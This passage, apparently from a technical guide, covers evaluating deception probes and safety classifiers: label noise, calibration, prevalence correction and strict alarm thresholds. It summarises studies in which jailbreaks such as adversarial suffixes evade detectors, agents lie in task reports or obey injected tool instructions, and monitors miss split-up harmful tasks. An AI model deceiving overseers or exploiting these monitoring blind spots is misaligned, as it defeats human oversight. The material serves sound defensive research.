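If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect probe has a measured AUROC of 0.95, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a measured AUROC of 0.91. In a test set with 30 transcripts per class, one lie mislabelled as honest lowers a perfect probe's measured AUROC by about 0.017. The effect on measured error rates can be worse. If 1 of 100 transcripts labelled honest is really a lie, a perfect probe appears to have a false positive rate of 1%, which may be as high as the developer can tolerate.

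Two people who label the same transcripts independently give some idea of how many errors to expect. Researchers usually summarise their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 90% of transcripts and each calls half of them deceptive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each calls only 10% deceptive, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. Raw percentage agreement can therefore make labels for rare behaviour look more reliable than they are.

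Many projects use a language model as the judge. Kazei had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model grade its own answers as correct, wrong or refusals, then had a Gemini model with web search grade all 784 again. The kappa between the two sets of grades was 0.78. Claude agreed with the Qwen judge on all 30 answers in another sample, but a sample that small is still consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 10%. Judges that use the same wrong answer key will also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is limited evidence that the grades are correct. In Kazei's dataset, 400 of the reference answers had not been verified.

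In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models under study, judged and filtered the answers, and a researcher then checked all that remained. The researchers also sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant to confirm that the model knew the truth before they called a false answer a lie. These checks make the labels more trustworthy, but discarding unclear cases also makes the test easier than real use.

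With only 300 transcripts, the developer can have two people label every one without seeing the prompt's instruction or the probe's score. The labellers should settle disagreements before anyone looks at the results. If the developer rechecks only the transcripts where the probe disagreed with the label, every correction raises the probe's measured performance, while wrong labels that agree with the probe go uncorrected.

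## Whether the probabilities can be believed

A probe's probabilities can be believed only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the transcripts given a probability of 0.9 should be deceptive. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration. If a probe gives 0.51 to every deceptive transcript and 0.49 to every honest one, its AUROC is 1, but anyone who takes its outputs as probabilities will think each transcript is about as likely to be honest as deceptive. A probe can also be calibrated but useless for classification. If it gives 0.5 to all 300 transcripts, it is perfectly calibrated on that set because half of them are deceptive, but it can't distinguish the deceptive transcripts from the honest ones.

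Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call calibration "the Achilles heel of predictive analytics" in *Calibration*. Calibration is the performance measure that studies of medical machine-learning models most often leave out, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery.

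### Levels of calibration

In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues rank definitions of calibration from the least to the most demanding:

- **Mean calibration.** The average predicted probability equals the overall share of positives.
- **Weak calibration.** The scores are also neither too extreme nor too moderate on average.
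- **Moderate calibration.** Among transcripts given a probability of 0.8, 80% are deceptive, and the same holds for every other probability.
- **Strong calibration.** The probability is right for every combination of input values.

Weak calibration comes down to two numbers. A probe's score is its estimate of the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the developer can fit a one-input logistic regression to new labelled transcripts:

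actual log-odds = *a* + *b* × score

The calibration intercept *a* should be 0 and the calibration slope *b* should be 1. If the intercept is 0 but the slope is 0.5, a transcript with a score of 4 has actual log-odds of only 2, so the probe outputs 0.98 when the correct probability is 0.88. An intercept above 0 means the probabilities are too low, although *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* has this the wrong way round.

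Strong calibration "occurs only in utopia", in the words of the abstract's title. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* explains that it differs from moderate calibration because people with the same predicted risk can have different predictors, and therefore different actual risks. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to a set of role-plays, 90% of them deceptive, and to an equally large set of negotiations, 50% of them deceptive. The probe is moderately calibrated on this mix, since 70% of the combined set is deceptive, but 0.7 is much too high for the negotiations. A developer can check for such differences by measuring calibration separately for each topic and source, much as the malnutrition study did for race, gender and hospital.

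### Why overfitting gives a slope below 1

Training pushes the scores of deceptive and honest transcripts apart, partly by using chance patterns that won't recur. On new transcripts, the weights on those patterns still make the scores vary, but in ways unrelated to deception. The scores therefore lie further from zero than the evidence justifies.

The difference-of-means probe from the section on overfitting shows how large the effect can be. The activations there had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the true class averages were 4 apart, and the developer had 150 transcripts per class. If the developer knew the true averages, the probe's score would equal the log-odds exactly. With estimated averages, new transcripts score about +8 or −8 on average, depending on their class, with a variance of 16 + 2*d*/150 for *d* dimensions. For two normal distributions like these, the actual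 log-odds are 16 × score / variance, so the slope is

*b* = 16 / (16 + 2*d*/150)

| Dimensions | Calibration slope | Share actually deceptive when the probe outputs 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 0.23 | 74% |

With 4,096 dimensions, this probe classifies 83% of new transcripts correctly but gives its chosen class an average probability of about 96%.

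Without a penalty, logistic regression can be badly overconfident, since on separable data nearly every output can end up close to 0 or 1. Too strong a ridge penalty pulls the probabilities too close to 0.5 and gives a calibration slope above 1. Choosing the penalty strength, lambda, for the highest accuracy doesn't ensure a good slope, because doubling every logit leaves the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Choosing it for the lowest log loss on held-out folds takes the size of the logits into account.

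### Measuring miscalibration

Machine-learning papers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort the test examples into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the share of positives, then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of examples. Another version compares the probability of the predicted class with the accuracy.

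Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose half the examples have a predicted probability of 0.82 and an actual frequency of 0.92, and the other half have a predicted probability of 0.98 and an actual frequency of 0.88. A single bin from 0.8 to 1 gives an ECE of 0, because the average predicted probability and the overall actual frequency are both 0.90. Splitting that bin at 0.9 gives an ECE of 0.10.

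ECE is also biased upwards in small samples, because chance differences between predicted and observed rates increase it whichever direction they go. For a perfectly calibrated probe whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ECE with ten bins averages about 0.13 on 60 test transcripts, 0.06 on 300 and 0.02 on 3,000. The bias is smaller when most predictions are close to 0 or 1.

Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a deceptive transcript and 0 for an honest one. Log loss is the average of the penalties that logistic regression minimises in training. Both reward honest probabilities, in the sense that no other prediction has a better expected score than the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.8:

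| Prediction | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

An overconfident prediction can score worse than a prediction of 0.5 on log loss but better on the Brier score, because squaring the error limits the penalty for a confident mistake. Both measures also depend on how well the probe separates the classes, so a low value doesn't prove good calibration. When positives are rare, almost any probe gets a low Brier score, so the developer should compare it with the score from always predicting the prevalence.

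A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability, which shows where the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. With perfect calibration, the curve lies on the diagonal. Measuring a frequency near 0.5 to within 0.1 takes about 100 transcripts, so a curve built from ten separate bins could need close to 1,000. The curve is usually smoothed by averaging over neighbouring predictions, which reduces this number. A common rule of thumb in clinical research is at least 200 positives and 200 negatives.

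With fewer examples, the calibration slope is more informative than a calibration curve, though still imprecise. If a calibrated probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores in each class, the 95% interval for its slope is about ±0.2 with 300 transcripts and ±0.5 with 60. The developer has to calculate the slope from scores on held-out folds, because overfitting can't be detected from scores on the training transcripts.

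McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for their three best probe designs for detecting high-stakes conversations. Most curves lay above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. The researchers attributed the poor curve on one medical dataset to too few examples per bin. For the mental-health posts, which the probes also ranked relatively badly, the researchers concluded that the probes had not properly learned the concept of high stakes.

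### Correcting the scores

If the probe ranks transcripts well, a developer can often correct its probabilities without retraining it. Platt scaling fits an intercept, *a*, and a slope, *b*, to labelled examples that the probe was not trained on, then uses *a* + *b* × score as the new score. Temperature scaling has no intercept and divides every score by one number, *T*. A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5. The 4,096-dimensional probe above, with its slope of 0.23, would need a temperature of about 4.4.

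Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can only go up as the score increases. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it overfits small samples. If the eight highest-scoring transcripts in the sample are all deceptive, isotonic regression gives every later transcript with a score in that range a probability of exactly 1 of being deceptive. Eight out of eight is consistent with a true frequency as low as 63%, and a single honest transcript in that range would make the log loss infinite.

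Simpler corrections can fail too. If every positive in the sample scores above every negative, Platt scaling has no finite solution, for the same reason as logistic regression on separable data. Temperature scaling has this problem only if the probe also puts every transcript in the sample on the correct side of 0.5. Platt scaling can also make the corrected probabilities almost the same for every example, as it did in 20% of Afrin and Shihab's fits to sets of 24 labels, where the slope was below 0.01. With a few dozen labels, temperature scaling is usually the safest choice if the class proportions are right.

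### Adjusting for prevalence

Half of the 300 transcripts are deceptive, but in use perhaps one in 1,000 will be. A probe that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data will then give probabilities that are far too high. By Bayes' rule, the odds of deception are the odds before seeing the transcript multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. The developer can therefore replace the old starting odds with the new ones:

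new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds in the training data)

An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds that an example is positive, before seeing the output, are 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 999 in use, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.009. Subtracting ln 999, or about 6.9, from every logit has the same effect.

The correction assumes that only the class proportions differ between training and use. Within each class, deceptive or honest, the distribution of activations must stay the same. This is doubtful in the running example, because the training lies were told on instruction and the real ones may not be. The developer also has to know the prevalence. If it is really one in 10,000, the corrected probability is 0.0009.

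The original probabilities must also be accurate. In the table above, the 4,096-dimensional probe outputs 0.99 when the actual frequency is 0.74. Adjusting for a prevalence of one in 1,000 turns 0.99 into 0.09 and 0.74 into 0.003, so the probe's estimate goes from a third too high to more than 30 times too high.

Afrin and Shihab tested a version of the correction that estimates the new class proportions from unlabelled scores. When they simulated a change in proportions alone, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true proportions lowered it to 0.173. On a different kind of task, where more than the proportions changed, the correction made the Brier score worse in 49% of cases and slightly worse on average.

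### The cost of artificial balancing

When one class is rare, many developers balance the data artificially by copying positives, discarding negatives or giving the rarer class more weight. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the classes equal total weight when they trained their linear probes. With 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counts 175 times as much as an ordinary one. This multiplies the estimated odds of spam by about 175, so an email with a 1% chance of being spam at the original proportions gets a probability of about 64%.

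This doesn't undermine their results, since they tested on balanced data and reported only ranking measures. But anyone who takes such a probe's outputs as probabilities has to undo the weighting by subtracting ln 175, or 5.2, from each score. This correction is only approximate for a penalised probe, because changing the weights also changes how strongly the penalty acts. A developer who wants more alarms can lower the threshold without changing the probabilities. Deliberately collecting 150 deceptive and 150 honest transcripts distorts the probabilities in the same way as weighting, but it is a sensible use of scarce labelling time, and the prevalence adjustment can correct the distortion.

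### Guard models

Most of the evidence on safety classifiers concerns guard models, language models trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. On BeaverTails, a set of replies that people have labelled for safety, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.109 to 0.323. The models were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their predictions a probability above 0.9. Calibration also depended on which model had written the reply. One version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.058 on Qwen's replies to jailbreaks and 0.394 on Zephyr's.

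Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured six guard models on BeaverTails before and after temperature scaling:

| Guard model | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion parameters | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.256 | 0.174 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 0.287 | 0.181 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.484 | 0.385 |
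| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0.484 | 0.322 |

The fitted temperature was 5, the maximum allowed, for both ShieldGemma models and both Llama Guard models, so a higher limit might have helped more. But temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so the ShieldGemma models still classified only 48% of the replies correctly. Pinneri and Louizos also found that rewording a reply could change its score drastically. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Even a model with a low ECE can be badly wrong about individual replies in this way.

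A low overall ECE can hide a prompt-injection detector's poor calibration on attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 on 778 harmless documents and 60 with hidden instructions to spread scams or misinformation. The ECE was 0.062 on all the documents and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Since attacks made up only 7% of the documents, giving every attack a probability near zero could add little more than 0.07 to the overall ECE.

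However, the figure of 0.907 isn't good evidence of miscalibration. On attacks alone, the error is 1 minus the average predicted probability. If 7% of documents were attacks, a detector that gave every document a probability of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. Biswas also reports that the detectors were nearly certain that the attacks they missed were harmless, but the alarm thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack had a probability below 0.028.

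A clearer case in the same paper is a Qwen model prompted to act as a detector. Biswas set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset, then ran the detector on documents with hidden instructions that change how a model answers, such as by making it reply in code. The detector still ranked these attacks above harmless documents 91% of the time, but it missed 80% of them and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Its scores had shifted down, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUROC of only 0.625 on the same documents, and no correction to its probabilities could raise that.

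Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a guard model's decision is correct. They used 13 datasets, holding out each in turn for testing. The lowest average ECE was 0.206, for a classifier judging the decisions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI. Assuming every decision was correct gave an ECE of 0.307. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 for separating correct decisions from wrong ones. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using such scores to choose which decisions to send for further checks, but not to estimate how accurate a guard model is.

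### Why old labels don't repair new data

Linear probes can be well calibrated on data like their training data, but calibration is harder to maintain when the data change. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two probe designs had an expected calibration error of 0.010 or less on each of four kinds of text.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 image-recognition networks to classify satellite images, and fitted a temperature on 400 clear images. On other clear images, the average ECE was below 0.04 before temperature scaling. With moderately heavy artificial cloud, accuracy fell from 84% to 34% and the ECE rose above 0.2 for all but one network. Temperature scaling could not correct this, because the temperature that suited the clear images was too low for the cloudy ones, where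 the probes were wrong far more often but remained confident. A network's calibration on clear images was also almost no guide to how its calibration would rank on cloudy ones.

Afrin and Shihab found the same difficulty with language models that judge whether answers are correct. They fitted corrections using 24 labelled answers from one kind of task, such as mathematics or coding, and applied them to another. They compared these with corrections fitted using only 16 labels from the new task. The table covers eight judges and 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task.

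| Correction | Average Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, old task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, old task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, old task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, and only temperature scaling fitted on the new task did better than that. Most of the improvement therefore came from making very overconfident judges less confident. Four stronger judges had better probabilities to begin with. For them, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the probabilities worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on the new task still improved them.

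The exact figures may not carry over to probes, because these judges wrote their probabilities as numbers in their replies, whereas a probe calculates its own from activations, and each test used only 24 answers. But old labels fail for a reason that applies to probes too. A correction learned from old data describes how scores related to labels there, and unlabelled new data can't show whether that relationship still holds. A few dozen labels from the new source will help more than further refinement on the original 300 transcripts.

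### When calibration matters little

Some uses of a probe need only a ranking. If a team reviews the 50 transcripts with the highest scores each day, a strictly increasing correction to the scores doesn't change which ones it reads. The same is true if the developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of current traffic. For these uses, the developer can skip recalibration and use the labels to test how well the probe ranks new data.

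Calibration matters when someone uses the predicted probability itself. For example, a reviewer may treat 0.9 as strong evidence, a developer may use the probability to weigh the expected harm of missing a lie against the effort of a review, or a team may add up probabilities to estimate how many transcripts are deceptive. Calibration also matters when several probes share one threshold, because a score of 0.8 has to mean the same thing for each probe.

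Recalibrating a probe without changing its threshold can make decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if its estimated probability of being correct was at least 0.5, and gave each abstention a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below this unchanged threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

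## Choosing an alarm threshold when positives are rare

A probe used as an alarm needs a single threshold, and when positives are rare the threshold has to be strict. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches every deceptive transcript but has a 10% false positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for each one it catches. Most papers summarise a probe by its AUROC, which gives little information about how the probe performs at a strict threshold.

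### What the AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve across false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01. A probe that detected no positives at false positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 might catch between 0% and 96% of the positives. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, it catches 50%, and 22% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but with real scores the percentages are often lower.

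A probe with a higher AUROC can make a worse alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) retrained a probe that predicts whether a Llama model will refuse a request, optimising only the part of the ROC curve below a 10% false positive rate. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant to keep the false positive rate under 10%, the true positive rate rose from 78% to 81% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach failed for a 5% limit, and Gao had already seen the test results, so the result serves as a counterexample but doesn't justify recommending the training method.

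The true positive rate at a stated false positive rate is more useful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), for example, reports it at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Either rate alone can mislead. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) applied a logistic probe with a fixed threshold of 0.5 to four sets of lies, and it caught between 1% and 96% of the lies, depending on the set. On the set where it caught 96%, its AUROC was only 0.64. The AUROC must be at least 0.96 × (1 − *f*), where *f* is the false positive rate, so the probe also flagged at least a third of the honest answers.

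### Jailbreak detectors at a strict threshold

The most thorough test of this kind is by Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They studied four detectors that use a model's internals to recognise jailbreaks:

- **MTK** compares a prompt's activation at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts.
- **GradSafe** compares the gradients a prompt produces (the changes that training on it would make to the model) with those of safe and unsafe examples.
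- **HiddenDetect** looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- **The linear probe** is a ridge-penalised logistic regression trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

The baseline was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is. The tests covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreak, none of which were in the probe's training data.

They first set each threshold so that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, raised an alarm. They then measured false alarms on harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat and WildChat. Finally, they reset the thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the linear probe's results, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

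| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False alarms on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, reset to 5% | Attacks caught, reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20% | 23% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama-3 | 12% | 17% | 88% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | 17% | 26% | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna | 16% | 15% | 77% | 40% | 19% |

The Dolly threshold gave two to five times as many false alarms as intended, and much of the apparent detection depended on them. With only 200 prompts, chance could push the true false-alarm rate to about 9%, but not to 20%. The probe had also trained on other Dolly prompts, so it gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, and a threshold based on those scores was too low for prompts from other sources. MTK had the same problem. When the researchers repeated its test with a ToxicChat sample as small as the Dolly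 one, they got fewer false alarms, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

After the reset, some families had a high AUROC and almost no detection. These examples are for MTK at the 5% threshold:

| Attack | Model | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, which adds an adversarial suffix | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3% |
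| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates | Mistral | 0.925 | 11% |

The SAA attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the top 5%. On Llama-2, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share of these attacks caught from 11% to 100%. The suffix lowered the scores. Across 850 harmful requests, MTK caught 94% on Llama-2 and 97% on Llama-3 without the suffix, but only 11% and 0.7% with it.

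At the 1% threshold, the linear probe on Llama-3 caught 41.6% of attacks on average, the highest rate for any internal detector. The probe was also the best internal detector on Llama-2 and Mistral. MTK had a higher AUROC than the probe on Llama-3 (0.962 compared with 0.938) but caught only 17% of attacks. The perplexity baseline had an average AUROC of 0.6 or less, yet it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, while the linear probe caught none on any of them. An average over attack types would have hidden this difference, so developers should report detection separately for each type.

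Detection of a single family could also depend on chance. Across 50 random seeds, MTK's average AUROC barely changed, but its detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Redrawing only the reference prompts gave the same range. The seeds in MTK's published code ranked first or second by average AUROC on every model, so a user with other reference prompts can expect somewhat worse results.

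Adding examples of a missed attack improved detection in some cases and reduced it in others. Replacing 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA raised detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven attack families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other families from 47% to 10%. A developer who patches a detector this way therefore has to retest it on every family.

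The exact percentages will not carry over to current systems. The models are old and small, and two of the detectors are partly the researchers' own adaptations. The averages give a family of 19 prompts the same weight as a family of 500. The attackers did not try to evade the detectors, and attackers who did would probably do better.

### Lies by agents, and what counts as one alarm

There is less evidence on deception, but it is similar. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressures such as a failing tool or a conflicting order. A language model then compared each agent's report with a record of its actions. The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and tested a linear probe for false claims on its activations.

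The probe's AUROC was 0.979. At a false positive rate of 1% it caught 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts, at 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were only 37 deceptive transcripts, so 18.9% is 7 of them, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 34%. The detection rate rose steeply because, as with SAA on Llama-2, many positives scored just below the strictest threshold.

Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate per turn but counted detections per transcript, and runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If a probe has a false positive rate *p* on each of *n* independent turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% rate over 16 turns gives a 15% chance. Gao gives the example of a 5% rate per check, which becomes 40% over ten independent checks. The chance is lower if false alarms tend to fall in the same transcripts.

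A developer should therefore count false alarms per unit of review, which may be a message, a transcript or a whole task. Gao did this for an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but with its threshold set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

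An alarm can also come too late to be useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a detection only if the first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal. The paper tested monitors that read the text of an agent's actions. The best had an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, but none was good at flagging these attacks within that window.

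### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive and that the developer's probe performs like the linear probe on Llama-2, detecting 36% of deceptive transcripts at a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 36 of them and misses 64. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest transcripts, or 999. Of the 1,035 alarms, 36 are real, or about 3.5%.

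By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which is 36 here. The table shows the share of alarms that are real for other values, with the true positive rate held at 36%.

| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8% | 76% | 97% |
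| 1% | 27% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because a stricter threshold would also reduce detection. The top row shows the result on a balanced test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports the share of flags that are correct at a prevalence of 8%. That figure is an estimate of how many requests to chatbots are malicious, and the paper acknowledges that it is only a stand-in for the rate of harmful behaviour by models. The rate of deliberate deception is unknown and presumably far lower, so a developer should report the result for several assumed rates.

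Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it changes with prevalence even if the probe and threshold stay the same. The probe in this example has an F1 of 0.53 on balanced data and 0.06 when one in 1,000 examples is positive.

### What a small test set can certify

A probe that raises no false alarms on a small test set may still have a false positive rate too high for use. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent negatives is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *r*, which gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

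upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Negatives tested, with no false alarms | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 150 honest transcripts in the running example could therefore show, at best, that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 2%, and only if none of them were used to train the probe. With 300 negatives, the upper bound is 1% if there are no false alarms and about 2.6% if there are 3.

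The true positive rate is also uncertain. If a probe catches 36% of 150 deceptive transcripts, the 95% interval is about ±8 percentage points. If those transcripts cover five kinds of lie, with 30 of each, the interval for each kind is about ±17 points. These intervals treat the threshold as fixed. If the developer set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using 150 honest transcripts, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores among them, so a single odd transcript can change the true positive rate a great deal.

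### Setting the threshold

The usual method is to score a set of negatives and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. This 95th percentile is an estimate, and the true false positive rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and found that about half of the thresholds chosen this way gave a false positive rate above 5%. Averaging the false positive rate over five folds did not help.

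Their remedy is a stricter threshold that keeps to the limit with, say, 95% confidence. Let *q* be the score that exactly 5% of all possible negatives exceed. A threshold breaks the limit only if it is below *q*. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at one of the sample's scores, with exactly *m* of the sample's negatives above it. That threshold can be below *q* only if *m* or fewer of the sample's negatives exceed *q*. The number that exceed *q* follows a binomial distribution, so the developer can calculate the chance that *m* or fewer do, and choose the largest *m* that keeps this chance below 5%.

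With 300 negatives, about 15 should exceed *q*. The chance that 8 or fewer do is 3.4%, and for 9 or fewer it is 6.5%. The developer therefore sets the threshold so that 8 of the 300 exceed it, instead of the 15 that the usual method would allow. This works for any probe and any distribution of scores, provided the negatives were not used in training.

The strictest choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among the n negatives in the sample. The true false positive rate will still exceed a limit of α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so keeping that probability below 5% takes at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) negatives. That is 29 negatives for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent negatives, so no threshold qualified even for a 10% limit, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count this as a false positive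 rate of zero.

If the developer trains on 75 of the 150 honest transcripts and uses the other 75 to set the threshold, they can guarantee a false positive rate below 5%, but not below 1%. They can easily generate a few hundred more honest transcripts, which don't need matching lies. They can also use unlabelled traffic, because nearly all of it is honest. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a lie, a sample of 3,000 would include about three lies, which would hardly affect a 1% limit. For a 0.1% limit, however, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, and if that score comes from a lie, the probe may miss most other lies.

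A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee a minimum detection rate. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for a threshold that would guarantee both for a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail at a task. For most limits, their method found no suitable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, which is useful to know before deployment. When both rates were guaranteed, they could also use the share of tasks that fail to calculate the minimum share of alarms that are real.

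### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that future negatives are independent draws from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues found that, among runs with a suitable threshold, the limit on false alarms held in 100% of runs on tasks like those used to set the threshold, but in 40% to 86% of runs on new tasks.

Gao had a similar result with the Qwen agent. A threshold set on 100 negative cases should have kept the false positive rate below 8.9%, but the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 new cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%.

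The shift can be much worse when harmless requests resemble harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five activation-based detectors that had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary test data. With their thresholds unchanged, the detectors each flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests matched to harmful ones.

The practical answer is to set the threshold on recent traffic from where the probe will run, and to repeat this when the traffic changes. A developer can notice a rise in false alarms without labels, because when positives are rare, the share of traffic flagged nearly equals the false positive rate. In the example above, 1.035% of traffic is flagged. A fall in the detection rate would hardly change that share, so the developer needs fresh labelled positives to detect it.

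### Is the alarm worth having?

Whether an alarm with 3.5% real flags is useful depends on what a false alarm costs. Clinical researchers handle this with net benefit, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define as

net benefit = true positive rate × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

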